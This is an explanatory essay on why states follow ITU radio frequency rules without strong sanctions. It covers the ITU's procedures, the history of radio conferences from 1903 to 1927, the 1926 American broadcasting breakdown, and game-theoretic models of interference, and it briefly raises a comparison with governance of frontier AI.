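# Why states follow ITU radio frequency rules without strong sanctions, and whether frontier AI has a comparable incentive

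## What do the ITU's radio rules require, and what happens to a state that breaks them?

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency through which governments share out radio frequencies and satellite orbits. It began in 1865 as a union for telegraph services and now has 194 member states. Its main instrument for radio is the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds every member. The treaty sets out which kinds of radio service may use which frequencies, how a state must clear a new transmitter with neighbours whose radio services it might interfere with, and how the transmitter is entered in an international register. The treaty provides for no fines and the ITU has no police, but most states follow the procedures.

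States need common rules because radio signals cross borders. ITU's Radio Regulations define radio waves as electromagnetic waves below 3,000 gigahertz that travel through space without an artificial guide such as a telephone line. A broadcast from a hill near a border carries into the next country, and a satellite can cover dozens of countries at once.

A receiver selects a station by frequency and picks up all the energy arriving on that frequency, whoever sent it. When two transmitters within reach of the same receiver use the same frequency, their waves add together at the antenna, and an ordinary receiver cannot separate them. Buzdugan (2010) explains in *Recent Challenges Facing the Management of Radio Frequencies and Orbital Resources* that the signal then deteriorates or disappears. Distance and low power prevent this interference, so thousands of stations around the world can share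 one frequency.

The treaty therefore forbids only harmful interference. Interference is harmful if it endangers a safety service such as air navigation, or if it seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts a radio service that operates under the Regulations. Under the basic duty in Article 45 of the ITU Constitution, all stations, "whatever their purpose", must operate without causing harmful interference to other members' services that comply with the Regulations. Article 6 requires each state to impose the rules on the operators it authorises, including private businesses. Article 48 makes an exception for military radio.

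### Who does what

Governments act in the ITU through their administrations, the departments or agencies responsible for meeting a state's obligations under the treaty. A satellite company or broadcaster has no standing there, so its administration files and argues on its behalf.

Every three to four years the administrations meet at a World Radiocommunication Conference to revise the Regulations. The 2019 conference drew more than 3,400 delegates from 163 states, and the Regulations run to over 2,300 pages, according to an ITU backgrounder. Each state has one vote, and although the conferences look for consensus, a minority can still lose. Rancy (2020), in *The global framework for managing the radio-frequency spectrum*, gives an example from his time as director of the ITU's radio secretariat. Eight countries, among them the United States, Japan and South Korea, wanted the 2015 conference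 to have the 28 GHz band studied for 5G mobile networks. They failed, put their concerns on record, and set aside large investments for the band anyway, but they could no longer expect the rest of the world to join them in using it soon.

Rancy directed the secretariat, the Radiocommunication Bureau in Geneva, which examines states' filings and keeps the register. The Radio Regulations Board has twelve elected members, who serve as individuals rather than as delegates of their governments. They approve the detailed rules of procedure, hear appeals against the Bureau's decisions and take up interference cases that the Bureau could not resolve. Rancy calls the conference's work legislative, the Board's judicial and the Bureau's executive. The comparison is useful but overstates the Board's power, because the Board, unlike most courts, has nobody to enforce its decisions.

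The Regulations distinguish three similar terms. An *allocation* opens a band to a type of service, such as broadcasting or maritime mobile radio. An *allotment* reserves a channel in an agreed plan for one or more countries. An *assignment* is an administration's permission for a station to use a particular frequency under stated conditions. States make allocations and allotments together at conferences, while each government makes its own assignments.

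### One new station

In some bands, the Regulations require a state to get its neighbours' agreement before building a transmitter near its border. APT's *Registration of Frequency Assignments in the ITU Master International Frequency Register (MIFR)* (2025), a guide that South Asian regulators adopted in November 2025, sets out the steps.

The administration must first coordinate the new station with other administrations. It sends the station's technical details to the Bureau, which publishes them in its circular, and then negotiates with the administrations whose stations the new one might disturb. In bands that a regional or world plan already divides up, the administration checks whether the plan lists its station and, if not, applies to change the plan. Coordination takes much longer for satellites. In early 2026 the Bureau needed 14 months just to publish a satellite coordination request,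 although the Regulations allow it four, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

Once the administration has the agreements and a date for switching on, it formally submits the assignment to the Bureau, a step called notification. For most land-based stations, it may do this no earlier than three months before use begins. The Bureau returns incomplete notices. It publishes complete ones in Part I of its circular so that the administration can check the published details, and then examines the notices against the Regulations.

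If the Bureau's finding is favourable, it publishes the notice in Part II and enters the assignment in the Master International Frequency Register, or Master Register. If the finding is unfavourable, it publishes the notice in Part III and returns it to the administration with reasons. A properly recorded assignment has international recognition, which means other administrations must take it into account when they make their own. The Bureau may later ask whether the station is still in use, and may cancel the entry if it receives no confirmation in time.

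Many transmitters never enter this process. States must notify, among others, stations that could cause harmful interference to another country's services, stations used for international communication, and any station for which they want recognition. They do not notify amateur stations, ships talking to each other or other mobile stations. The register still held more than 1.4 million terrestrial assignments in about 2005, by the ITU's count at the time, and 2.6 million in 2022, according to newSpecial (2022). The ITU backgrounder also gives 2.6 million, with over 200,000 more added every year, and counts more than 1.1 million assigned frequencies for space services.

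### What the ITU can do to a violator

When a foreign station causes harmful interference, the injured administration first contacts the administration responsible for that station. Most international cases are resolved at this stage by the governments or operators concerned, according to ITU News' *WRS-22*. If that fails, the injured side can ask the Bureau for help. *Dispute Resolution under the ITU Agreements*, written by the space lawyer Jakhu in 2010, notes that the Bureau may act only at a state's request, and can only analyse the case and recommend a remedy, which neither side has to accept. The Board can then make its own recommendation, which is also non-binding. If the case is still unresolved, it goes to the next World Radiocommunication Conference, which may be years away. In Jakhu's view, the delegates there decide mostly on wider political grounds.

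Italy's neighbours, for example, have complained to the Board about Italian FM stations that interfere with their own. On the Board's instruction, the Director of the Bureau wrote to the Italian foreign ministry and asked Italy to take all necessary measures against the interference and to shut down the stations it had never coordinated. Italy had replied by the Board's meeting in March 2026, but most of the affected countries reported a lack of progress. France said the interference to its station at Bonifacio in Corsica persisted, but French and Italian officials had agreed on a method for calculating which stations were compatible. The Board also learned at that meeting that interference to a French satellite network, the subject of a separate complaint, had stopped.

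The ITU also publishes criticism. In a group of cases about satellite navigation, the Board "noted with great concern" that the interference had persisted and urged administrations to prevent such transmissions, which is about as strong as its published language gets.

The ITU's firmer powers concern the register. The Bureau can refuse a favourable finding, and the ITU can delete entries that no longer correspond to a working station. In March 2026, for example, the Board had a request before it to cancel the assignments of a small satellite network called KSU_CUBESAT. Losing an entry may badly hurt an operator that has invested in a satellite. But a transmitter without an entry can still operate if its government allows it. The ITU cannot fine the government, seize the equipment or switch the station off. Jakhu and Buzdugan both state that the ITU has no power to impose sanctions, and Buzdugan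 adds that it can legitimise the use of a frequency but cannot guarantee it.

Members could change this by amending the Constitution at their Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. For the November 2026 conference in Doha, Lithuania proposed stronger measures against attacks on satellite signals, according to LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying a Reuters report. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) mentions no new power over violators in its summary of the results, though delegates may have agreed on more than this summary of priorities includes.

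A state that breaks the rules may also face a softer penalty, which is losing elections to ITU bodies. The ITU had upheld complaints against Russia for interfering with satellite signals before the Doha conference, where Russia sought seats on the Board and the ITU's 48-member Council and won neither. The two Board seats for its region went to candidates from Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026). It is hard to say how much the interference contributed to Russia's losses, given the war in Ukraine and the number of rival candidates from the region.

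### The arbitration nobody has used

On paper, states have arbitration as a stronger remedy. Article 56 of the ITU Constitution lets them settle disputes about the ITU treaties by negotiation, through diplomatic channels, under other treaties between them or by any other method they agree on. If they adopt none of these, a state may take the dispute to arbitration under Article 41 of the Constitution's companion treaty, the ITU Convention.

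The complaining state starts arbitration by sending the other state a notice. The two then have a month to agree whether individuals, administrations or governments should arbitrate. If they can't agree, governments do. Each side appoints one arbitrator within three months, and those two choose a third. The majority's decision is final and binding. The procedure is weak where it relies on the accused state to appoint an arbitrator, because Article 41 has no rule for what happens if it doesn't. Between states that have joined a 1992 Optional Protocol, the ITU's Secretary-General appoints an arbitrator for a party that fails to do so. The protocol also makes arbitration between these states compulsory at the request of either side, unless they have agreed on another method.

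The Dutch Treaty Database's *Optional Protocol on the Compulsory Settlement of Disputes Relating to the Constitution* lists 64 states bound by the protocol, the same number Jakhu counted in 2010. They include Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, Russia, China, France or Germany. India signed in 1992 but never ratified.

No state is known to have used either route. Jakhu reported in 2010 that no state had used the Article 41 procedure or the protocol. Scavuzzi dos Santos (2013) said the same of the protocol, and this was still true in 2016.

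The absence of the largest powers explains only part of this. Italy and Slovenia are both parties to the protocol, so Slovenia could apparently compel Italy to arbitrate over the FM stations, but it has sent reports to the Board instead. Perhaps Slovenia sees little to gain, since Article 41 makes an award binding but provides no means of enforcing it. An Italian government that ignores the Board could also ignore three arbitrators, though this would do some further harm to its reputation.

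### What "self-enforcing" means

Fear of the ITU, then, cannot be why states follow its rules. Buzdugan attributes compliance to the members' goodwill, "to the extent available", and suggests that in a crowded market this goodwill probably depends on the economic interests of their own companies. If it does, compliance may be more reliable than if it depended on good behaviour alone.

A rule is *self-enforcing* when each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it, as long as the others keep it, even if no outside authority punishes violations. This must hold for every party whose conduct matters, because one neighbour that has a powerful transmitter and is unwilling to comply can spoil a frequency.

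When a government moves a transmitter off a frequency that a neighbour already uses, the rule is self-enforcing if the government would have lost its own listeners by staying, because the two signals would have ruined each other. Compliance is voluntary if the government had the stronger transmitter and nothing to lose by staying, but its officials moved anyway because they think a state should honour its treaties. That compliance may end with the next minister. A state may also comply because others enforce the rule. Italy told the Board in March 2026 about steps it had taken to satisfy the European Commission and avoid an infringement procedure, the legal action that the Commission can bring against an EU member state. To the extent that this threat influenced Italy, the pressure came from an outside authority with more power over Italy than the ITU has.

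The benefit of keeping a rule may come later. A state may give up a small advantage today because its neighbour would otherwise stop coordinating with it next year. Such a rule is still self-enforcing, because no third party has to impose the loss.

Self-interest does not always lead states to follow the Radio Regulations. Two broadcasters who both want to reach an audience have good reason to avoid interfering with each other, but a state that jams a foreign signal wants the interference that Article 45 of the ITU Constitution forbids. Even when a government coordinates with other states out of self-interest, it may use its police and courts to make the companies it licenses comply.

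Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. As with radio, the question is whether a developer, or the state in which it works, would do better by keeping a common rule than by breaking it, if its rivals kept the rule and nobody would punish a breach.

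## Why did states first agree on radio rules between 1903 and 1927?

The first international radio rules grew out of a dispute over whether stations using different companies' equipment could exchange messages. Around 1900, radio operators sent Morse code, mostly between ships and the shore, and Guglielmo Marconi's company dominated the business. Its contracts forbade users of its equipment to exchange messages with anyone who used another make, even in an emergency, according to *The Untold History of "Harmful Interference" in the Regulation of Radio Frequency* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025). In 1902 Prince Heinrich of Prussia, the German emperor's brother, tried to send President Theodore Roosevelt a courtesy telegram while sailing home from the United States, but couldn't because his ship's radio was not a Marconi set.

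A state's reasons for joining affect why it would keep the rules. A state that joined so that foreign coast stations would accept its ships' messages could lose that service if it broke the rules, whereas one that joined to protect its stations from interference had to hope that other states would avoid causing interference in return.

### Berlin, 1903

Delegates from nine countries met in Berlin in August 1903 at Germany's invitation. Reinhold Sydow, the German postal official who chaired the discussion, said they should aim to prevent a monopoly for a single system and to stop the different systems from interfering with each other. His main complaint, in the minutes published as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), was that Lloyd's, the London shipping insurance market, had agreed to use only Marconi equipment in its shore stations, which ignored calls from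 ships with other systems. Germany also had a commercial interest in open access, because German inventors were building rival systems.

Germany's draft also focused on the monopoly. It required coast stations to accept messages from any ship, publish their wavelengths and charge reasonable rates. It had no clause on interference, as a British delegate pointed out when Germany proposed one during the conference. The new clause asked states to organise their stations, "as far as possible", to avoid interfering with others.

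But interference was already a practical problem. Sydow told the delegates that, with every system in use, two stations communicating with each other would disrupt any other pair within range. He argued that if governments allowed several systems to compete, they would need rules to prevent interference between them. Italy's delegate replied that several systems would make it harder for warships to communicate with coast stations, and that a single international system would be better.

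Britain held back, saying that its Post Office had no monopoly over wireless messages to foreign countries or to ships outside territorial waters, so the government would need new powers from Parliament. It said Parliament would be reluctant to grant them if they harmed businesses that had set up lawfully. The French delegate, Bordelongue, said this was a reason to hurry, because the longer governments waited, the greater the number of established interests they would harm.

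The conference produced eight short articles as the basis for a treaty, including one requiring coast stations to serve ships whatever equipment they carried. Seven delegations proposed the articles to their governments, according to the text reproduced in Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). Britain and Italy were not among the seven.

### The rules of 1906

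Thirty states attended the next Berlin conference in October 1906, according to ITU News' *Celebrating the Radio Regulations* (2016). The treaty text in the US Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907) lists 27 signatories, with Austria and Hungary counted separately.

Article 3 of the convention required coast stations and ships to exchange messages regardless of the radio system either used. Many of the detailed regulations resembled postal rules. They capped charges at 60 centimes a word for coast stations and 40 for ships, and set out how governments would settle accounts and refund customers.

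Article 8 required states to organise their stations, again "as far as possible", so as not to disturb others. The regulations made this more specific by limiting a ship's transmitter to one kilowatt in normal conditions, requiring all stations to use no more energy than they needed, and allowing test transmissions only if these did not interfere with other stations.

They also set aside two wavelengths for public traffic between ships and the shore, 300 and 600 metres, or about 1,000 and 500 kilohertz. Each coast station had to use one of them for this traffic, and every ship had to be able to use 300 metres unless it was too small to carry the equipment. Tenhula and Frank describe these wavelengths as a way to reduce interference between types of transmission. But they also helped ships and coast stations find each other, because many stations shared the same wavelength. Ships had a good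 reason to follow the rule, since a ship that ignored it would have had trouble reaching anyone.

The regulations adopted three dots, three dashes and three dots, now known as SOS, as the distress signal. Any station that heard it had to stop its own traffic until the rescue messages were finished. The signal is already in the 1906 text, although ITU News dates it to 1912.

Governments also had to report their public ship and coast stations to the telegraph union's bureau in Berne, including each station's call letters, range, equipment, wavelengths, opening hours and rates. They sent in changes every month. The bureau printed the list and made sure that no two stations had the same call letters. The list was a directory, and being in it gave a station no claim against later users. Protection for recorded frequencies developed after 1927.

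The 1906 rules included a penalty. If a ship broke them repeatedly and its own government ignored complaints, another government could give notice and then let its coast stations refuse that ship's messages. Coast stations could also refuse to transmit to ships from countries outside the convention. States could punish violators without any central authority because each had a service to withhold. Refusing service worked less well against interference, since a ship that nobody would answer could still transmit.

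The treatment of warships is some of the best evidence that governments cared about interference for its own sake. Article 21 exempted naval and military stations from most of the convention, including the duty to carry everyone's messages, but still required them to answer distress calls and, in loose wording, to avoid disturbing other stations.

### Why Britain and Italy resisted

Both governments had contracts with Marconi that barred them from exchanging messages with stations using other equipment. Britain could not accept Article 3 in full without breaking its contracts, so the conference let each government exempt some coast stations if it opened others in the same area that served all ships. Eighteen states declared they would not use this exemption. *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906) describes the negotiations from the American side.

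The United States then demanded the same duty between ships. The chief British delegate told the Americans that his side "would fight us tooth and nail". Britain offered to accept the duty for messages about saving life and property, but the Americans refused and won the vote. To keep Britain from leaving, the conference moved the duty into a supplementary agreement that states could sign separately. Twenty-one did, but Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not. Tower was a delegate and was pleased with the result, so his account may favor the American side. But the treaty text supports his account of the contracts. Italy signed with a written reservation that it could not ratify until its agreement with Marconi expired or the company agreed to an earlier date.

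Opponents of Article 3 also argued that different systems could not communicate effectively and that existing ones were vulnerable to interference. The Americans replied that their navy had tested eight systems together over three years. They said neighbouring stations with different systems had operated without trouble, while some with the same system had interfered with each other. If the Americans were right, giving one company the whole market would not have eliminated interference.

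Tower describes no comparable fight over Article 8, so in 1906 states argued hard about market access but agreed fairly easily on interference. They may have agreed because all of them suffered from interference, but the words "as far as possible" also meant that the duty required little of them.

The US Senate took until April 1912 to approve the convention. At hearings in 1908, Marconi's American company opposed it, mainly because of the duty to exchange messages, while most other American wireless companies supported it. Massie, a small company that also opposed it, argued that inventors would soon overcome interference and that a treaty would remove their reason to try. Rear Admiral Manney, a US delegate at the 1906 conference, told the senators that wireless was "simply chaos" and that the more powerful of two stations overcame the weaker.

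Manney's point is a problem for any claim that interference alone makes everyone cooperate, because a powerful station could ruin a neighbour's service and keep its own. Ryan (2012), in *The ITU and the Internet's Titanic Moment*, quotes the log of the McCulloch, a US government ship, from November 1909. A commercial operator broke in on the ship's official message and announced that he would drown it out to show that his spark was stronger. The message got through about 50 minutes after the ship first sent it.

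### The Titanic and the London conference of 1912

The Titanic sank on 15 April 1912. Another ship, the Californian, was less than ten miles away by Tenhula and Frank's account, but its radio operator was not listening. According to Ryan, the disaster began the transfer of authority over radio from the free market to the ITU.

States began agreeing on radio rules before the Titanic sank, so the disaster explains at most part of their cooperation. In 1906 they agreed on wavelengths, licences for ships' stations and a distress signal, and accepted Britain's invitation to meet next in London. The US Senate approved the 1906 convention nearly two weeks before the sinking so that the United States could attend the London meeting.

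The Titanic disaster influenced what the London conference agreed in June and July. Delegates adopted a common wavelength for distress calls and required ships to keep radio silence at regular intervals so that operators could listen for them. They also put the duty to exchange messages between ships into the main convention, which Britain had refused to accept six years earlier. A contract that stopped ships from exchanging messages would have been hard to defend after the disaster, but the timing alone does not prove that this changed Britain's mind. The duty not to disturb other stations did not change.

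Ryan also repeats a story that the Californian failed to answer the Titanic because it had a radio from Telefunken, Marconi's German rival. This is doubtful, since the two ships had exchanged messages earlier that day. The new silence periods would not have helped if nobody on the Californian was at the radio.

States could agree more easily on safety than on Marconi's contracts, because any ship might need help. In 1909 the passenger ship Republic collided with the Florida, and its distress call helped save more than 1,200 people from both ships. A nation whose ships answered foreign distress calls could reasonably expect foreign ships to answer theirs.

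### What the Washington conference added

The London rules were still mainly about ships. The Belgian Congo had proposed adding rules for traffic between fixed stations on land, in a submission printed in *Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin. Propositions*. Governments planned to meet again in Washington in 1917, but the First World War delayed the conference until 1927. By then, broadcasters and aircraft were also using radio.

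Eighty countries took part in the 1927 conference, which Herbert Hoover, the US Secretary of Commerce, chaired. The American delegation included broadcasters, amateurs and companies such as AT&T and RCA. Delegates agreed on the first table that allocated bands to services, dividing the frequencies from 10 kilohertz to 60 megahertz among fixed, maritime, aeronautical, broadcasting, amateur and experimental uses. Ryan dates the first table to 1912, but ITU News puts the allocation of bands to services in 1927.

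The two wavelengths set in 1906 helped ships and coast stations find each other. The table also kept different services apart, so that a broadcaster, for example, would not use a frequency that ships needed. Stations had to stay far enough from the edge of their band to avoid serious interference with the service next to it.

The new regulations left states considerable freedom. Under Article 5, an administration could assign any frequency to any station on the "sole condition" that it did not interfere with another country's services. Administrations agreed to follow the frequency table, and to give notice of stations, only where they believed a station could cause serious international interference. A government could therefore choose any frequency for a weak transmitter far from any border, which made the rules easy to follow.

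The convention extended the duty to avoid interference to all stations, "whatever their object may be", and protected the services of authorised private companies as well as those of governments. It kept the qualifier "so far as possible", and the treaty did not define harmful interference until 1947. The conference also set up a technical committee, the International Radio Consultative Committee, to study radio questions between conferences.

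The rules now dealt mainly with interference between services. States had settled the duty to serve rival equipment in 1912, and crowding had become a more urgent problem as stations grew in number and variety.

### The American breakdown of 1926 and 1927

Shortly before the Washington conference, the United States government lost the power to assign frequencies. The Radio Act of 1912 required private stations to have a federal licence, and the Commerce Department used these licences to set their wavelengths and hours. Zenith, a radio company, broke the limits on its hours, and on 16 April 1926 a federal court held that the department had no authority to impose them. In July the acting Attorney General concluded that the department could not regulate stations' transmitting power, frequency or hours.

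Hoover gave up the next day, 9 July. He told would-be broadcasters that they would have to find out themselves whether a wavelength was free and would proceed "entirely at their own risk". He asked stations to regulate themselves, but they did not. By March 1927, according to a letter that Tenhula and Frank quote, more than 200 new stations had started on whatever wavelengths they chose, causing a great deal of interference. Existing stations were also free to change wavelength or raise their power.

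Congress passed a new Radio Act early in 1927, within about eight months of Hoover's announcement. It created the five-member Federal Radio Commission and gave it power to license private stations and make regulations to prevent interference.

This comes close to a natural experiment. The technology changed little over those months, while the government's power to assign frequencies disappeared and then returned. Many stations crowded onto occupied frequencies instead of spreading out over the free ones or agreeing to share, which suggests that the fear of ruining each other's broadcasts was not enough to keep them apart. A new station on an occupied wavelength had no audience to lose at first, and some owners may have wanted to claim a place before Congress acted. The 1912 Act still made wilful or malicious interference a crime, punishable by a $500 fine or a year in prison, but this did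 not prevent the disorder.

In 1959, the economist Ronald Coase challenged the usual view that a government must allocate radio frequencies. The US Supreme Court had taken that view in 1943 because only a limited number of stations could operate without interfering with each other. Coase replied that land and labour are limited too, yet people buy and sell them. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2009) explains his alternative. The law would define who may transmit on which frequency, and the owners of these rights could then sell them or pay a neighbour to reduce its interference. On this view, American radio lacked clear rights in 1926, and a regulator was only one way to supply them.

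Coase, Hazlett and others also argue that the courts were beginning to supply these rights. In November 1926, four months after Hoover gave up, an Illinois court heard a case between the Tribune Company, an established Chicago broadcaster, and a newer station, Oak Leaves. The court treated a station's earlier use of a frequency as giving it something like a property right against newcomers. If other courts had followed, the disorder might have ended without a federal commission. The Radio Act prevented this by ruling out private ownership of frequencies. Scholars disagree about whether Congress was reacting to the case, and Tenhula and Frank cite work by Charlotte Twight that argues it was not.

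The objection is partly right. The eight months before Congress stepped in were too short to show that courts would have failed. But one ruling by a state court is also thin evidence that they would have succeeded, especially against stations in other states. Hazlett and colleagues point to the later success of auctions, in which the US government had sold 27,484 radio licences for $52.6 billion by the end of 2008. These sales show that companies will pay for rights to use frequencies, but the government had defined the licences before it sold them, so the sales don't show that judges could have created such rights fast enough in 1926.

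The Illinois court protected the earlier user of a frequency, Coase wanted the government to auction clearly defined rights, and Congress wanted a commission to choose the users, but all three approaches needed a public authority that could order a station off the air. None of them claimed that the 200 new broadcasters would have divided up the frequencies on their own. States have no such authority above them, so if their radio rules hold, it must be because of something the American stations lacked.

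## Is radio interference a problem that solves itself?

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show what the American stations of 1926 lacked. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, each want to run one station near their border, and two equally good channels are free. If the stations use different channels, each reaches its listeners, which is worth 3 to each state. If they use the same channel, they drown each other out and each state gets 0. The table lists A's result first.

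| | B uses channel 1 | B uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses channel 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| A uses channel 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Once A is on channel 1 and B is on channel 2, neither can gain by moving, because moving would ruin its own station. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium when nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. This is a coordination game, in which each side does best by fitting its choice to the other's. Each government needs to know which channel the other has taken, which it can learn from a published list, but neither needs to threaten the other.

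In the game, a state with a working service would lose a payoff of 3 by moving onto its neighbour's channel, but many of the new American broadcasters had nothing to lose because they had no audience yet. The game also assumes there is a channel for everyone. With three stations and two channels, two stations have to share or one has to stay off the air, and a list of who uses which channel does not settle which stations those should be.

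### When both want the same channel

Now suppose channel 1 carries further and is worth 4, while channel 2 is worth only 2.

| | B uses channel 1 | B uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses channel 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 2 |
| A uses channel 2 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |

Both states still prefer either division to a collision, and either division will hold once they reach it. But each wants channel 1, and each may stay on it and wait for the other to move. Game theorists call this the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go.

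The political scientist Stephen Krasner argued in 1991, in *Global Communications and National Power*, that this kind of conflict is typical of international communications. He argued that states generally knew which outcomes they all wanted to avoid but fought over which of the acceptable ones to choose, and that the more powerful states usually won. Many scholars at the time explained international agreements as remedies for cheating and poor information, and Krasner thought they had missed the main issue.

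In his account, states allocated radio frequencies with little conflict before the 1970s, a situation close to the first table. New technologies then changed what states wanted and how much power they had, and disputes grew sharper. Where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, as they did over broadcasting into other countries, they made no common rules and the stronger states did as they pleased.

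*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a reason power should matter in such disputes. Fearon defines the more powerful state as the one that loses less while there is no agreement. That state can wait longer, so the other side gives in first. In a dispute over radio interference across a border, it could be a large country most of whose listeners live far from the border, whatever the size of its army.

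The 2015 dispute over the 28 GHz band only partly fits Krasner's argument. Power alone does not easily explain why the losing side included the United States, but the losers could afford to invest in the band anyway, and weaker states might not have been able to.

Iordachescu (2014), in *Governing Transnational Commons Through Strategic Associations*, also doubts that bargaining between governments explains enough. Her example is the 900 MHz band, which Western Europe reserved for digital mobile phones in 1987. Telephone operators negotiated the technical standard through a voluntary European association that decided by consensus. In 1986 they had eight competing proposals, and they shelved the one that scored best in tests because not everyone supported it. The eventual standard, GSM, combined the Scandinavian industry's preferred method of sharing a channel with French and German contributions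 to modulation and coding, so the parties did not have to choose one side's preferred standard over another's.

This correction is useful, but it weakens Krasner's argument less than it may seem to. Many of the operators were national postal and telephone administrations with a favoured domestic manufacturer, so industry and state were not clearly separate. They were also choosing equipment for a band that was still mostly empty, and compromise is harder when one side already occupies the frequency the other wants.

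### Why a lasting deal is harder to reach

Krasner treated disputes over distribution and problems of cheating as rival descriptions of international politics. Fearon thinks states usually face both, one after the other. Almost any agreement could take several forms, so states must first bargain over which one to adopt. Then they have to keep it, although each may be tempted to cheat. This second problem resembles a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each party gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both break it than if both keep it.

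His model has two states and two possible deals. Each state prefers a different deal, but both prefer either one to none. They hold out until one concedes, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. Once they agree, they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each threatens to stop cooperating for good if it catches the other cheating.

States that care a lot about the future find it easier to keep a deal, because the threat of losing it is more serious. But they also bargain harder over its terms, because they put more value on the years they will benefit from a better deal and mind waiting less. In Fearon's numerical example, winning the bargaining is about 20 per cent better than losing it, and governments discount future benefits by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they agree within a year 63 per cent of the time. If they discount the future by only 5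 per cent, the same formula gives 39 per cent, and the average wait doubles from one year to two.

This effect depends on how the bargaining works. When states can make any number of compromise offers, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. Fearon claims only that harmful standoffs will sometimes occur where a long future would seem to favour cooperation. The conditions for such standoffs exist in radio, because a frequency plan or a satellite's place in orbit can be valuable for decades. Negotiations could therefore be slow, as they often are for satellites, even if the resulting agreements are easy to keep.

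He also points to a bias in the evidence. States have little reason to negotiate seriously over a deal they expect others to break, so researchers who study serious negotiations will mostly find cases where cheating was a manageable problem. Even if Krasner is right that states argued over shares rather than violations, violations may still have been important, because something may already have been keeping them in check.

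### How much a station gains by spreading out

Whether a state can gain by breaking a radio agreement depends partly on physics. Claude Shannon's capacity formula gives the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry data reliably: W × log₂(1 + S/N), where W is the bandwidth in hertz, S is the power of the wanted signal and N is the power of the noise. Doubling the bandwidth doubles this rate if the ratio of signal to noise stays the same. Doubling the signal power helps much less when the signal is already strong, because S is inside the logarithm.

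Suppose two states with equal transmitters share a band. If either spread its power evenly over the whole band, its signal would be 100 times as strong as the background noise. If they agree to use half the band each, concentrating the same power in half the bandwidth doubles each state's signal-to-noise ratio to 200. Each then gets ½ × log₂(201), or 3.83 bits per second for each hertz of the shared band.

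State A could break the agreement by moving some of its power into B's half. It would gain bandwidth there, but its receivers would also pick up B's signal. If that signal reaches them as strongly as A's own, noise and interference in B's half total 201 units, compared with one unit of noise in A's half. Even the last bit of power that A uses in its own half gains it as much as the first bit would in B's half. Moving any more power would lose A more than it gained, so A does best to keep all its power in its own half.

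If the interference is only one tenth as strong as the wanted signal, B's half contains 21 units of noise and interference. A does best to put 55 per cent of its power in its own half and 45 per cent in B's. Its rate rises to 4.60, while B's falls to 2.20. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because B has the same temptation, and if both spread their power evenly, each gets log₂(1 + 100/11), or 3.33, which is less than the 3.83 they had under the agreement.

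The figures below come from the same calculation for other strengths of interference. They are illustrative and don't describe any actual pair of stations. The last column shows how much weight a state must put on the future for the threat of losing the agreement to deter it.

| Interference compared with wanted signal | Both keep to their halves | A spreads, B does not: A's rate | A spreads, B does not: B's rate | Both spread | Weight on the future needed |
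|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3.83 | no gain possible | – | 0.99 | none |
| One half | 3.83 | 3.91 | 1.56 | 1.57 | 0.04 |
| One tenth | 3.83 | 4.60 | 2.20 | 3.33 | 0.61 |
| 7 per cent | 3.83 | 4.80 | 2.39 | 3.75 | 0.93 |

Weak interference makes an agreement to divide a band harder to keep, because a state that receives little interference gains more from using its neighbour's half and loses less if the neighbour does the same. When interference is below about 6.6 per cent in this example, both states do better if each uses the whole band than if each uses half, so they should not agree to separate. Most stations that are far apart are in this position.

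Strong interference has a drawback too. When the two signals are equally strong, separation is an equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which both states spread and get 0.99 each. A state that went back to its own half while the other kept spreading would get only 0.79. Each state will therefore keep to its own half if it expects the other to, and spread if it doesn't, which makes this an *assurance game*. A crowded band can stay crowded even if every user would prefer an orderly one. Rules and registers may be most useful here, because states can follow them without the threat of punishment once they expect others to.

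Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, prove the general results behind this example. They studied devices such as Wi-Fi routers, which share frequencies without individual licences, and treated interference as noise, as the example does. Spreading power evenly across the band is always the best reply to others who do the same. If the total interference at each receiver is weak enough, everyone spreading evenly is also the only equilibrium when the parties choose just once. The loss from spreading can be very large. When interference is one quarter as strong as the wanted signal, neither of two systems that both spread can exceed about 2.3 bits per second per hertz, however much power they use. If they used separate frequencies, their rates would keep rising with power.

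Real stations serve many receivers in different places. Listeners at the border may get the foreign signal as strongly as their own, while listeners 50 kilometres inland hardly notice it. A government has little reason to cheat if it cares mostly about listeners at the border, but may be tempted if it cares mostly about those inland.

### Keeping a deal by threatening to end it

States choose their frequencies repeatedly. Suppose each state keeps to its half of the band until one of them breaches the deal, after which both use the whole band permanently. In the example with interference at one tenth, a state that keeps the deal gets 3.83 in every period. If it cheats, it gets 4.60 for one period and 3.33 in every later one.

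Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. The discounted average payoff from cheating is (1 − δ) × 4.60 + δ × 3.33. Keeping the deal yields 3.83, so it is at least as good as cheating when δ is at least (4.60 − 3.83) / (4.60 − 3.33), or about 0.61.

A period is the time the other side takes to notice the breach and respond. A government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would be deterred even if the other side took about five years. With interference at 7 per cent, the victim would have to respond within about nine months. Fearon's model has the same feature. If states could detect and answer cheating instantly, nobody would gain by it. Interference that matters tends to get noticed because it disrupts a service people use, although finding the transmitter responsible can take longer.

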